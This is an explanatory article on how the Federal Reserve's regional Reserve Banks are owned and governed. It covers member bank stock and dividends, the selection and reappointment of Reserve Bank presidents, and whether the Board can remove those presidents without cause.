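# The Federal Reserve's Regional Banks as Member-Owned Bodies with Public Power

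## The parts of the Federal Reserve and the rules on federal officers

The Federal Reserve System, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Congress created it in 1913 and substantially rebuilt it in 1935. Its main job is monetary policy, which means influencing the availability and cost of credit. Its structure is unusual for a central bank because it combines a federal agency with twelve corporations whose stock commercial banks hold. The committee that sets monetary policy includes members from both the agency and the corporations.

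### The Board, the Reserve Banks and the FOMC

The agency is the Board of Governors, in Washington. The President nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them, for terms of fourteen years. Under the part of the U.S. Code headed *Creation; membership; compensation and expenses* and the section after it, no two governors may come from the same Federal Reserve district, no more than one term may run out in any two-year period, and the President may remove a governor early only "for cause". One governor serves as chair for four years, again by the President's choice and with the Senate's consent. Kevin Warsh took over as chair on May 22, 2026, according to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*

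If every governor served a full term, a President in office for eight years would fill four of the seven seats, which is a majority of the Board but only a third of the committee that sets monetary policy. A President can fill more seats when governors leave early.

Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks covers one district, and every commercial bank that belongs to the System (a member bank) must hold stock in the Reserve Bank of its district. Each Reserve Bank has a president who runs it. Directors of the Bank choose its president, subject to the Board's approval, and the President of the United States has no part in the choice.

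The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which brings together governors and Reserve Bank presidents, decides whether the Reserve Banks buy or sell securities in the market. These purchases and sales are called open market operations. When the Reserve Banks buy, commercial banks' reserves grow and credit becomes easier. Sales have the opposite effect. *Should the Federal Open Market Committee Be Abolished or Changed?* (Hackley, 1971), a paper meant to help the Board respond to bills then before Congress, calls the committee a unique agency because it has no offices, building, employees or money of its own, and the President does not appoint all of its members. The Board alone controls two other tools, the discount rate (the interest that Reserve Banks charge on their loans to banks) and the reserves that banks must keep.

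The seven governors hold seven of the FOMC's twelve votes, and the president of the New York Reserve Bank always holds one. The other eleven Reserve Bank presidents rotate through the remaining four in one-year terms, on a schedule given in the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*.

| Reserve Banks that share the seat | Voter in 2026 | Voter in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | New York | New York |
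| Boston, Philadelphia, Richmond | Philadelphia | Richmond |
| Cleveland, Chicago | Cleveland | Chicago |
| Atlanta, Dallas, St. Louis | Dallas | Atlanta |
| Minneapolis, Kansas City, San Francisco | Minneapolis | San Francisco |

Under the Federal Reserve Act's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee*, the Reserve Banks' seats on the committee are filled by annual election, not by rotation. Each board of directors in a group has one vote, and the boards may elect a Reserve Bank's first vice president instead of its president. Presidents who have no vote on the committee still attend its meetings and join the discussion. Once the committee has decided, no Reserve Bank may act on its own or decline to take part.

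### Why Congress mixed bankers and government

In the Panic of 1907 the United States was the only major financial power without a central bank, so it had to rely on the financier J.P. Morgan to organize private investments and credit lines to steady the banking system. Congress set up a commission the next year under Senator Nelson Aldrich. The commission's plan drew heavily on a secret meeting of financiers on Jekyll Island, Georgia, in November 1910. The participants used first names and told people they were going duck hunting, because they suspected that the public would not welcome a central bank that bankers had helped design.

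According to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*, the Aldrich plan called for a National Reserve Association with a board of forty-six, six of them appointed by the government. One of the six would head the association, and the government had to choose that person from three names the association supplied. Committees in both chambers of Congress attacked the plan for giving bankers too much power, the Democrats opposed it in their 1912 platform, and Woodrow Wilson's victory that year ended its chances of becoming law.

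Carter Glass, the Virginia congressman who drafted the replacement, disliked central institutions of any kind. He wanted as many as twenty regional banks, mostly controlled by bankers and supervised by the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who oversees national banks. Wilson asked for a central board above them, and the two then disagreed over who should sit on it. Glass's draft let the banks select three of the board's members, who would have had to cut their banking ties before taking office, but Wilson removed those three seats.

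In *An Adventure in Constructive Finance*, Glass (1927) recalled bringing a delegation of leading bankers to the White House to change President Wilson's mind. Wilson heard them out and asked them to name a civilized country with important government boards "on which private interests are represented". Then he asked which of them thought the railroads should choose members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads. Nobody had an answer. Glass was writing fourteen years later and had come to revere Wilson, so the exact words deserve some caution. But he was describing his own defeat, and the outcome is in the statute. As compensation, the bankers got a Federal Advisory Council of twelve bankers who could meet with the board and advise it.

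The Federal Reserve Act, which Wilson signed on December 23, 1913, separated the member banks' role from federal supervision. Member banks owned the stock of the Reserve Banks and helped run them. The Act created no Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), and the supervising body, then named the Federal Reserve Board, consisted entirely of presidential appointees, including the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency.

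### How monetary policy moved to Washington

Nobody in 1913 seems to have expected open market operations to matter much. Congress let the Reserve Banks buy and sell securities partly to make their discount rates effective and partly, as Glass later explained, to invest idle funds. Each Bank traded for its own account. During the 1920s the Banks noticed that purchases in one district affected markets in the others, and in 1922 five of them formed a committee to coordinate. The Federal Reserve Board replaced that committee in 1923 with one under its own supervision, and in 1930 a conference of all twelve Banks took over. Each of these bodies was weak because any Reserve Bank could refuse to take part. According to Richardson, Komai and Gou, in *Banking Act of 1935*, several did refuse in February and March 1933, during a nationwide banking crisis.

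In June 1933 Congress put an open market committee into law for the first time. It had twelve members, one from each Reserve Bank and none from the Board. Under the text of the Act, which Hackley reprints, a Reserve Bank could stay out of an operation by filing a notice within thirty days, although Richardson and colleagues describe the committee's decisions as binding on the Banks. Marriner Eccles, who became head of the Federal Reserve Board in late 1934, complained to Congress that the committee could start a policy but not approve it, the Board could approve a policy but not start it, and the directors of the Reserve Banks, more than a hundred people around the country, could then ignore it.

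Eccles's first bill proposed a committee of three Board members and two Reserve Bank representatives. He soon turned against this design, objecting that a single Board member could side with the two Reserve Bank heads and impose a policy that all the other Board members opposed. His amended plan gave all the power to the Board, with five Reserve Bank heads as advisers, and made the Board answerable to the White House. At the hearings, Eccles argued that Board members should serve at the President's pleasure, because no administration could manage the economy without control of the monetary system (Richardson and Wilcox, *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent*, 2024).

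The House passed that plan with few changes. In the Senate, it was opposed by Carter Glass, by then a senator, whose position had not softened. Glass told his colleagues that the government had "never contributed a dollar" to the Reserve Banks, and some senators thought that the banks whose money was at stake should have the majority on the committee. Glass defended the resulting compromise without much warmth. It gave the committee seven governors and five representatives of the Reserve Banks. Henry Steagall, who had to sell it to the House, stressed that the public side would win by 7 to 5 even if all five bank representatives voted together against the governors.

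The new committee began work on March 1, 1936. (New York shared a seat with Boston until it got a permanent one in 1942.) The 1935 Act took away the individual Reserve Banks' discretion over open market operations, and histories usually present it as a transfer of power from the regions to Washington. But the banks' presidents as a group gained power. Under the 1933 law they could only make recommendations to the Board, and now five of them had a vote on the decisions. When the plan was for two seats, Emanuel Goldenweiser, the Board's research director, had warned the House that a vote would give the heads of the Reserve Banks more power over open market policy than they had ever had. Wilson had kept the banks' nominees off the central board. The feature of the Fed that causes the most constitutional trouble today came twenty-two years later, when Congress seated Reserve Bank officers alongside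 the Board on the committee.

The same Act reduced the President's control over the governors. It took the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller off the Board, lengthened the governors' terms from twelve years to fourteen, and restored the rule that a President needs cause to remove a governor. The 1913 Act had included that rule, but the words "for cause" were dropped in 1933. Apparently no one noticed at the time, and Glass said "I must have been asleep" when a witness pointed out the omission.

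Richardson and Wilcox conclude that Congress wanted to keep the President far from monetary policy. They wrote in November 2024, openly anticipating litigation, and their reading fits the Senate better than the House. Almost all of the sixty witnesses who testified in the Senate criticized presidential control. In the House, Steagall praised the final bill because it secured "Government control" against private bankers. Members of Congress in 1935 saw dangers in both presidential control and control by private bankers, and they disagreed about which was greater.

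### Officers, appointment and removal

Whether the 1935 compromise is lawful depends on a few constitutional terms. The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, governs the selection of "officers of the United States". It does not cover ordinary employees, such as a payroll clerk at a federal agency. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) and Lucia v. SEC (2018), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. In Lucia, the Court decided that the administrative law judges who hear cases within the Securities and Exchange Commission are officers.

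Federal officers are either principal or inferior. The President must nominate principal officers, such as the Secretary of the Treasury, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under the supervision of a higher officer, though many have considerable power. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. The standard example of an inferior officer is the independent counsel in Morrison v. Olson (1988), a prosecutor whom a special court appointed to investigate a former Justice Department official.

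Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no provision on removing federal officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the traditional default that whoever appoints an official may also dismiss that official unless a statute provides otherwise. The President can dismiss the Treasury Secretary, who serves at will, for any reason or none, but can dismiss a Fed governor only for cause. Many for-cause statutes list the permitted grounds, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement over policy is not enough. The statute covering Fed governors has only the words "for cause", with no list of grounds.

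Congress's power to protect officials from removal has been in dispute for a century. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the President to get the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court allowed Congress to give for-cause protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. The Court ruled on May 27, near the end of the Senate's hearings on the banking bill. Most of the senators and witnesses who discussed the case had expected that result and thought it would cover the Fed too.

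The Supreme Court overruled Humphrey's Executor on June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter. On the same day, it upheld the for-cause protection of the Fed's governors in Trump v. Cook. Slaughter dealt only with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service reads it to mean that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause.

Neither case was about the Reserve Bank presidents, who are insulated from the White House in a different way. The President does not appoint them. They run corporations with private stockholders, and five of them vote on national interest rates. A for-cause clause will probably no longer shield public power from presidential control at most agencies. How far can private ownership and private participation shield it instead?

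## What member banks own in a Reserve Bank

By the end of June 2026, member banks had paid $40.9 billion for their stock in the twelve Reserve Banks, according to an unaudited quarterly report from the Federal Reserve (2026). But this stock carries few of the rights that usually come with company shares.

### Buying the stock

Every national (federally chartered) bank must buy stock in its district's Reserve Bank. Under Section 2 of the Federal Reserve Act, a national bank that fails to join the Federal Reserve System forfeits its charter rights once a federal court confirms the violation. State-chartered banks may choose to apply for membership.

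In 1913 nobody could be sure that the banks would buy enough stock, so Congress allowed the System's organizers to offer stock to the public if the banks' subscriptions fell short, and to place any remainder with the Treasury. Shares held by the public or the Treasury would have carried no vote. The banks bought enough, and the Treasury never had to take any.

A member bank must subscribe to Reserve Bank stock equal to 6 percent of its capital and surplus. The Federal Reserve's Regulation I, the Board's detailed rules on the stock, defines capital and surplus roughly as what investors have paid the bank for its shares, minus any accumulated losses. Retained profits do not count, so the figure can be much smaller than the equity on the bank's balance sheet. Mutual savings banks, which have no stockholders, instead subscribe 0.6 percent of their deposits, as the Board restated in the Federal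 Register (2022).

*Section 5. Stock Issues; Increase and Decrease of Capital* of the Federal Reserve Act sets the par (face) value of each share at $100. A member bank pays half when it subscribes, and the Board can demand the other half later. At present, members have paid only the first half, or $50 a share.

A bank cannot choose how much stock to hold. The Reserve Banks adjust each member's holding automatically from its quarterly financial report, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review 2026 processing dates for Capital Stock adjustments*. A bank must buy more shares when its capital and surplus grow and return some when they shrink.

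### The dividend

For a century every member was entitled to a dividend of 6 percent a year. Congress changed this in December 2015, in a highway funding law known as the FAST Act. Under the Federal Reserve Act's *Section 7. Division of Earnings*, a bank with total assets above a threshold now gets the smaller of 6 percent and the yield from the latest auction of ten-year Treasury notes. Banks at or below the threshold still get 6 percent. The statute sets the threshold at $10 billion, but the Board adjusts it every year for inflation. Its rule in the Federal Register (2025) sets it at $13.182 billion through December 31, 2026.

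A Reserve Bank pays the dividend only on the half of the subscription that the member bank has paid in. The dividend is cumulative, so a Reserve Bank that misses one still owes it.

The table shows how the rules apply to two banks, the first with total assets below the threshold and the second with total assets above it. The Treasury yield of 4.25 percent is an assumption.

| | Bank with $200 million of capital and surplus | Bank with $10 billion of capital and surplus |
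|---|---|---|
| Subscription (6 percent) | $12 million (120,000 shares) | $600 million (6 million shares) |
| Cash paid in | $6 million | $300 million |
| Amount the Board can still demand | $6 million | $300 million |
| Dividend rate | 6 percent | 4.25 percent |
| Yearly dividend | $360,000 | $12.75 million |

The larger bank's dividend changes by $3 million for every percentage-point change in the ten-year Treasury yield. In 2016 large members got only about 2 percent, which would have given this bank $6 million. The 6 percent ceiling limits its dividend to $18 million. That ceiling has not mattered so far because ten-year yields have not exceeded 6 percent for decades, according to the financial blog Wolf Street's *Fed's Operating Losses Declined to $19 Billion in 2025*.

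A bank that outgrows the threshold gets the lower rate on all its stock. For example, a bank with $1 billion of capital and surplus has $30 million paid in. If its total assets rose past $13.182 billion, it would lose $525,000 a year in dividends at the same assumed yield. Members below the threshold earn well above the Treasury rate on stock that the Reserve Bank will redeem for what they paid.

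### Surplus, the Treasury and the deferred asset

A Reserve Bank pays its expenses first and then the dividend. The rest goes into its surplus, a cushion against losses, until the combined surplus of the twelve Reserve Banks reaches a limit. Section 7 still lists this limit as $6.825 billion, but a January 2021 law lowered it to $6.785 billion. The combined surplus is at the limit, so any further profit goes to the Treasury, normally in weekly payments.

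The figures for 2024 and 2025 below come from the Federal Reserve's audited statements, and those for 2026 from the unaudited June report.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss from operations | −77.6 | −18.7 | 14.1 |
| Dividends to member banks | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Payments to the Treasury | 3.5 | 6.3 | about 5.2 |
| Paid-in capital at the end of the period | 37.2 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
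| Deferred asset at the end of the period | 216.0 | 243.5 | 235.5 |

(The Treasury's figure for 2026 is a calculation: $13.2 billion of earnings after dividends, less the $8.0 billion by which the deferred asset fell.)

The Reserve Banks lost money because they paid more interest on deposits and short-term borrowing than they earned on their securities. In 2025 they earned $155.3 billion in interest and paid $167.4 billion.

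When a Reserve Bank's income does not cover its costs, its dividend and its share of the surplus, it stops paying the Treasury and records the shortfall as a "deferred asset". If a Reserve Bank falls $10 million short one week, for example, it records a $10 million asset. If it has $4 million to spare the next week, it keeps the money and reduces the asset to $6 million. It starts paying the Treasury again only when the asset reaches zero. The asset measures future profits that the Reserve Bank will keep instead of sending to the Treasury. The Treasury does not owe the Reserve Bank this money.

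Each Reserve Bank does this calculation separately. Some were profitable enough to send the Treasury $6.3 billion in 2025, even though the combined deferred asset grew by $27.5 billion.

An ordinary company could not treat its losses as an asset in this way. The auditor, KPMG, notes that the statements follow the Board's accounting manual, not the generally accepted accounting principles that American companies use. At the end of 2025, the Reserve Banks reported $45.9 billion in capital, made up of paid-in capital and surplus. Without the deferred asset, they would have reported a deficit of about $198 billion.

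Member banks kept receiving dividends while the Reserve Banks were losing money. In a 1922 opinion, published as the Federal Reserve's *Appendix B. Dividends*, the Board's general counsel, Walter Logan, advised that a Reserve Bank could pay the dividend in a bad year out of surplus from earlier years. Under the current accounting, the surplus stays intact and the dividend adds to the deferred asset. The Treasury bears the cost by waiting longer for its payments.

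That wait could be long. The deferred asset was $243.9 billion at the end of March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's first-quarter report (2026), and it fell by $8.4 billion over the next three months. At that rate, it would take about seven years to disappear. But the Reserve Banks' income from Treasury securities was about 50 percent higher in the second quarter than in the first, and that may not last. At the average rate of decline for the first half of the year, the asset would take nearly fifteen years to disappear.

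### How the stock differs from ordinary shares

A member bank cannot sell its Reserve Bank stock, as owners of ordinary company shares usually can, or pledge it as security for a loan. It can only return the shares to the Reserve Bank, which refunds what the member paid, plus the dividend since the last payment date. The refund cannot exceed the stock's book value, and the Reserve Bank may first deduct anything the member owes it. A bank that withdraws voluntarily must give six months' notice, unless the Board waives the requirement, and a national bank must give up its national charter to leave.

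Ordinary shareholders also have a claim on a company's residual profit, the money left after it has paid everyone else, so their dividends or the value of their shares can rise without limit if it does well. Member banks have no such claim. They received $1.6 billion in dividends in 2024, when the Reserve Banks lost $77.6 billion, and $0.9 billion in the first half of 2026, when the Reserve Banks made $14.1 billion. If a Reserve Bank closes, it pays its debts, then pays its members any dividends due and the par value of their stock. The United States takes the remaining surplus.

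Member banks elect six of the nine directors of their Reserve Bank. Each bank has one vote however much stock it holds, unlike in most companies, where shareholders with more shares have more votes. The two banks in the table have one vote each, although the larger has paid in fifty times as much as the smaller.

A member bank is liable for its Reserve Bank's debts up to twice the par value of the stock it has subscribed to, whereas ordinary shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested. For the smaller bank in the table, that limit is $24 million, four times the cash it has paid in.

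Reserve Bank stock is probably most like preferred stock in an ordinary company, which usually pays a fixed dividend and has no claim on further profit. But unlike investors in preferred stock, member banks are required by law to buy their shares and cannot sell them.

Member banks have paid in $40.9 billion, which funds only about 0.6 percent of the Reserve Banks' $6.96 trillion in assets. Most of the remaining funding comes from banknotes and deposits, including $919 billion deposited by the Treasury.

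### A condition of membership or a real stake

These rules can be read as making the stock a condition of membership with a fixed return. The federal government argued something close to this in court after the FAST Act cut the dividend. The American Bankers Association, the main trade group for US banks, had sued together with Washington Federal, a bank that took a national charter in 2013, arguing that the banks had a contract. According to the association's magazine, the ABA Banking Journal (2017), Washington Federal paid more than $24 million for 479,610 shares in exchange for a promised 6 percent dividend. The government replied that no contract existed and compared the stock to the fees that regulated companies pay to a regulator, according to Meinert (2017). It also described the dividends as government benefits that Congress was free to adjust, which the ABA Banking Journal called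 inaccurate.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the banks' case in October 2017. When Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, it expressly reserved the right to amend it, according to the case summary in Midpage's *American Bankers Association v. United States* (2017). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019, holding that the banks had not shown either a contract with the government or a property interest that the government could have taken from them, according to Midpage's summary of the appeal. Congress can therefore change the return on the stock even for banks that bought it when the rate was 6 percent. The dispute was only about the dividend, not the banks' right to get back the money they had paid in.

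On another reading, the stock gives banks a real financial stake and a voice. The American Bankers Association estimated that the 2015 dividend cut would cost large members about $1.1 billion in 2016 and $17 billion over ten years. Members also bear some liability for their Reserve Bank's debts. Only member banks can vote for directors, which worries critics who think banks should have no say in an institution that supervises them. Hayes (2019), in *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence*, describes this criticism but finds that the Reserve Banks have mostly chosen Federal Reserve insiders as their presidents, not candidates from the industry.

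The financial terms fit the first reading better. An owner with a claim on profits would want the Reserve Banks to make more money, but member banks gain nothing from higher profits once their dividend is safe. By their own account, the Reserve Banks seem to have kept dividends out of their decisions from the start. The New York Fed explained in its first annual report, which it quoted in 1964, that it had avoided pushing its funds into a market where interest rates were already falling. In those circumstances, it wrote, "no thought could be given to earning dividends".

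Banks have a much larger financial interest in the Fed's decisions as depositors than as shareholders, so the case for a real voice does not depend on the dividend. In 2025 the Reserve Banks paid $147.7 billion in interest on deposits, mostly to banks and similar institutions, which is 87 times what they paid in dividends. A bank can earn that interest without being a member, but it needs the stock to vote for directors, some of whom help choose the Reserve Bank's president.

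## How Reserve Bank presidents are chosen and removed

Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, six elected by member banks and three appointed by the Board of Governors. Normally, only the three appointed directors and three of the elected ones can vote on the Bank's president, and the Board must approve their choice. The Board can also remove a sitting president, but the law does not make clear how strong a reason it needs.

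### The nine directors

| Class | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Vote on the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (three directors) | Member banks | Member banks | No |
| B (three directors) | Member banks | The public | Yes, with one exception |
| C (three directors) | The Board of Governors | The public | Yes |

The exception covers Class B directors who work for a company that owns a bank or savings institution, according to *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes* (2026), a report from the Fed's inspector general. No Class B director may work for a bank itself, and Class C directors may not even own bank stock. The Board picks one Class C director as chair of the Reserve Bank's board and another as deputy chair.

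Gregory Haile, a former college president who now runs Upwardly Global, chairs the Atlanta Fed's board in 2026. The deputy chair is James Etheredge, a former head of the consulting firm Accenture in North America. Georgia CEO's *Atlanta Fed Announces 2026 Board Chair and Deputy Chair, Reelections* (2026) also lists Cynthia Day, who runs Citizens Trust, as a Class A director. The member banks in Group 3 reelected her for three years.

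Under the U.S. Code's *Class A and class B directors; selection*, the Board divides each district's member banks into three groups by size, measured by capital. Each bank may nominate one candidate for Class A and one for Class B, and each group then fills one seat in each class. Under provisions reprinted by the Philadelphia Fed, an officer or director of a member bank can become a Class A director only through that bank's own group.

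Suppose a district has 10 large member banks, 40 medium ones and 150 small ones. Each group elects two of the six directors, so one large bank's vote counts as much as the votes of 15 small banks. Without the groups, the 150 small banks could fill all six seats.

### Why bankers lost their vote on the president

Until 2010 all nine directors voted on the president, and member banks had elected six of the nine. The financial crisis of 2008 drew attention to the conflicts of interest this could create, above all in New York.

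Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was a Class A director of the New York Fed in March 2008, when it lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Stephen Friedman, a Class C director who chaired the New York Fed's board, was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. In September 2008, Goldman became a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve Board's rules barred Class C directors from being directors or shareholders of such companies. The New York Fed asked the Federal Reserve Board for a waiver. While the request was pending, Friedman bought more than 37,000 additional Goldman shares.

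Friedman was also leading the search for the New York Fed's next president. In January 2009 the directors chose William Dudley, who had been Goldman's chief US economist. Friedman resigned that May, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the share purchases. The New York Fed's general counsel said the purchases had broken no rule.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended Class A directors' vote on Reserve Bank presidents. The Board's administrative manual, which the Federal Reserve OIG quotes, attributes this change to concern about conflicts of interest. A Reserve Bank supervises banks and lends to them, so bankers on its board had been helping to choose the head of an institution that oversaw their own employers. Class A directors may no longer sit on a search committee, join the other directors' deliberations about candidates or vote on a reappointment. They may still give the committee their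 opinion of a candidate, as any outside banker may.

The Dodd-Frank Act also ordered a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October 2011 the GAO reported that some directors had ties to firms that borrowed from the Fed's emergency programs, and that such ties could appear to be conflicts of interest. But it found no evidence that directors had taken part in decisions about those loans. It advised the Reserve Banks to recruit directors more widely and to be more open about their ethics rules and waivers.

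Member banks now elect half of the directors who vote on a president, and they may also influence the selection of the other half, the Class C directors. At nine of the twelve Reserve Banks, Class A directors help recruit or approve Class C candidates before the names go to the Board. The Federal Reserve OIG warned in September 2026 that this practice may give member banks "undue influence" over the whole board of directors. The Board's secretary agreed to reconsider it and expects to propose a change by the second quarter of 2027.

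The inspector general also looked at what directors learn about monetary policy. Directors cannot directly access the FOMC's confidential papers, but some have received briefings before its meetings and joined calls afterwards. The Board's secretary replied that these briefings contain nothing confidential. The inspector general was not fully convinced, and cited the minutes of a Reserve Bank meeting where the Bank's president discussed the previous day's FOMC meeting and the likely path of inflation. This was an opportunity to pass on confidential information, but the minutes do not show that anyone did so.

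The hiring record that Hayes examined is probably the best evidence against the critics' claim that bankers control the choice of presidents. If they did, the Reserve Banks would presumably have hired more presidents from banking and fewer from inside the Federal Reserve.

### From vacancy to office

Raphael Bostic, who had led the Atlanta Fed since 2017, announced on November 12, 2025 that he would retire when his term ended on February 28, 2026. The Class B and Class C directors began planning the search for a successor, and their search committee publicly opened the search in December.

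According to the Atlanta Fed's *Search Timeline*, the committee began by hiring the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, holding sixteen listening sessions with business leaders, branch directors and advisory councils, and surveying staff and the public. In March, Haile told Reuters (2026) that the committee would consider candidates from anywhere in the country who were willing to engage with people across the district. Interviews would begin within about thirty days.

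Once a search committee has a finalist, the Board's ethics staff in Washington reviews the candidate's finances, and the governors interview the candidate and decide whether to approve the appointment. The Class B and Class C directors formally appoint the president only after the Board approves, according to the Atlanta Fed's guide to the search. Between 2021 and 2024 the Board approved six presidents.

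The first round of Atlanta's search never reached the Board, and accounts of the reason differ. *Atlanta Fed chief selection delay gives Warsh a say* (Marte and Mohsin, 2026) cites people familiar with the search, who said it went on hold when it became clear that it could not finish before Kevin Warsh took over as Fed chair in late May. Schneider (2026) reported that the search had been nearly complete in the spring and that the delay was meant to let Warsh review any proposed candidate.

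The Wall Street Journal blamed the restart of the search more on a lack of consensus about the first finalists, according to 杨's Chinese summary of its report, *美联储独立性再受冲击*. The Atlanta directors favored Rebecca Patterson, a former executive at the hedge fund Bridgewater, but she never reached the interviews with the Board. Marc Sumerlin, an economic adviser to President George W. Bush, dropped out of consideration.

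The White House has no formal role in this process. But some of President Trump's advisers discussed getting the job for Michael Faulkender, a former deputy Treasury Secretary, according to the same summary. Marte and Mohsin also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, were watching the search closely. The White House and the Treasury did not respond to their questions.

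A Fed chair's interest in a search is normal, since the Board has to approve the appointment and governors usually interview the finalists. It would be a much bigger change if the White House used the chair or the Board to get its own candidate appointed. The public reports show that advisers were interested, but not that they affected the outcome.

The Atlanta Fed was still searching for Raphael Bostic's successor in mid-September 2026, according to *Raphael Bostic is ‘looking for the next chapter’ after leading Atlanta Fed* (Donastorg, 2026). Cheryl Venable, the bank's first vice president, has served as interim president since he left. Atlanta is due to get a vote on the FOMC in January 2027. If Atlanta still has no permanent president then, the Reserve Banks that share the seat could elect Venable to it because she is first vice president.

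### Reappointment every five years

Presidents serve five-year terms, and all twelve terms end on the last day of February in years ending in 1 or 6. Someone who takes office partway through a term serves only the rest of it. Atlanta's next president will therefore need reappointment by February 28, 2031. Presidents normally retire at 65. If their directors agree, those first appointed after 55 may serve for up to ten years, but not beyond age 75.

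Reappointment requires the same two votes as appointment, one by the Class B and Class C directors and one by the Board. The Board does not have to give a reason for refusing. Because the terms end together, a majority of the Board could in principle replace all twelve presidents at once by refusing to reappoint them, without formally removing them.

This made the latest round unusually tense. Trump had been demanding lower interest rates and had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. The Board usually treats the vote as a formality and holds it shortly before the presidents' terms end. This time it voted on December 10, 2025, more than two months early, according to American Banker's *Fed unanimously reappoints all regional presidents*. It approved all eleven presidents who wanted another term (Bostic, the twelfth, did not), and no governor dissented. Fortune (2025) reported that the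 announcement surprised investors and eased fears about the Fed's independence.

The Federal Reserve Board (2025) said the Reserve Banks' directors had started their reviews a year earlier, assessing each president's work with people in the district, management of the Bank and contribution to the wider System. The Board did not list views on interest rates among the factors. Stephen Miran, a governor whom Trump had appointed in 2025 and who wanted much lower rates, joined the unanimous vote for all eleven.

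### Two removal clauses

The unanimous vote settled the presidents' terms until 2031, but the Board can also remove a president mid-term. In May 2026, David Wilcox, the economist who wrote with Gary Richardson about the 1935 Act, gave a talk at a Hoover Institution conference on how much the law protects presidents from removal, titled *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have “For Cause” Protection?* (Wilcox 2026). His slides quote the Federal Reserve Act's two removal clauses.

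| Who loses the job | Who decides | Words of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A Fed governor | The President | "unless sooner removed for cause by the President" (section 10, or 12 U.S.C. 242) |
| An officer or director of a Reserve Bank | The Board of Governors | "the cause of such removal to be forthwith communicated in writing" (section 11(f)) |

The first clause limits the President's reasons for removing a governor. The second might also limit the Board's reasons for removing a Reserve Bank officer, or it might only require the Board to send a letter to the person removed and to the Reserve Bank. No court seems to have ruled on the question, because the Board has never removed a Reserve Bank president or first vice president. Trump v. Cook, which upheld the governors' protection, was about the first clause.

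The argument that Reserve Bank presidents have real protection from removal starts with the word "cause". Elsewhere in the Act, Congress let superiors dismiss staff "at pleasure", and Wilcox thinks it significant that Congress did not use those words here. It would also be odd to require a written cause if any cause were enough.

But Congress wrote "for cause" into section 10 of the same Act in 1913, so it knew how to limit a power of removal. Section 11(f) contains no such limit and only requires the Board to communicate its reason. On this reading, the Board could dismiss a president for voting against a rate cut and satisfy the law by saying so in a letter.

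The drafting history supports the second reading more than the first. The bills that Carter Glass and Senator Robert Owen introduced in June 1913 let the central board remove a Reserve Bank's officers only for "incompetency, dereliction of duty, fraud, or deceit". The House then also required an opportunity for a hearing and the approval of the President of the United States. The Senate deleted the grounds, the hearing and the President's approval, and its version became law.

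Congress deleted a list that would have ruled out dismissals over policy, but kept the word "cause". Wilcox has not yet established why. The change may have been a concession to win a Democratic senator's vote in the banking committee, where the bill had little support to spare. Wilcox suggests that the result may have been a deliberately ambiguous compromise between full protection and none.

Congress wrote section 11(f) in 1913, before the FOMC existed, with the people who ran regional banks in mind. It cannot have had a view on whether the Board may dismiss someone over a vote on interest rates, so the history gives only limited support to either reading.

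In 1935, Congress gave the presidents that vote and, in the same law, five-year terms. The fixed term is fairly weak evidence that the Board cannot dismiss them whenever it likes, because federal law often combines a fixed term with dismissal at will. US attorneys, for example, have four-year terms, but the President can dismiss them at any time.

### What a majority of the Board could do

The difference between the two readings matters most if a President gets a majority of governors who are willing to act together. Four governors are a majority of the Board but have only four of the twelve votes on the FOMC, so they would lose a vote to cut rates 8 to 4 if the other three governors and the five voting Reserve Bank presidents opposed it.

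If section 11(f) requires only a letter to remove an officer, the four governors could dismiss the five presidents for opposing them. The Class B and Class C directors would choose the replacements, but the four could refuse to approve anyone who disagreed with them. They could also dismiss the first vice presidents, who would otherwise fill in. With the five seats empty, the four would win by 4 to 3. Section 11(f) also covers directors, so the majority could remove those who kept proposing candidates it opposed.

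If section 11(f) protects the Reserve Bank presidents, the four governors would need a reason for dismissal that a court would uphold, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. A dismissed president could sue and argue that the stated reason was inadequate or a pretext. That would make a mass dismissal much harder, but a U.S. President's allies might still look for misconduct by individual Reserve Bank presidents.

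Bostic's departure shows why this was already a worry. In 2022 Bostic disclosed having unintentionally broken the Fed's rules with some personal investments. In 2024 the Fed's inspector general found no evidence that Bostic had traded on inside information, but said the violations created an appearance of it. According to 杨's summary of the Journal's report, the Board feared in 2025 that the administration might use the violations to demand Bostic's removal after a reappointment. Bostic has said the decision to retire was entirely personal.

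Section 11(f) also lets the Board "suspend" an officer. Read literally, it requires the Board to communicate a cause only for removals, so a majority might try to suspend a president without giving a reason. Under either reading, the Board can reject a new candidate or refuse a reappointment in 2031 without explanation.

If no governors left early, a U.S. President would fill a fourth seat on the Board, and so gain a majority, only late in a second term. Wilcox calculates that this would leave at least one year to use the majority. He does not think the threat is imminent.

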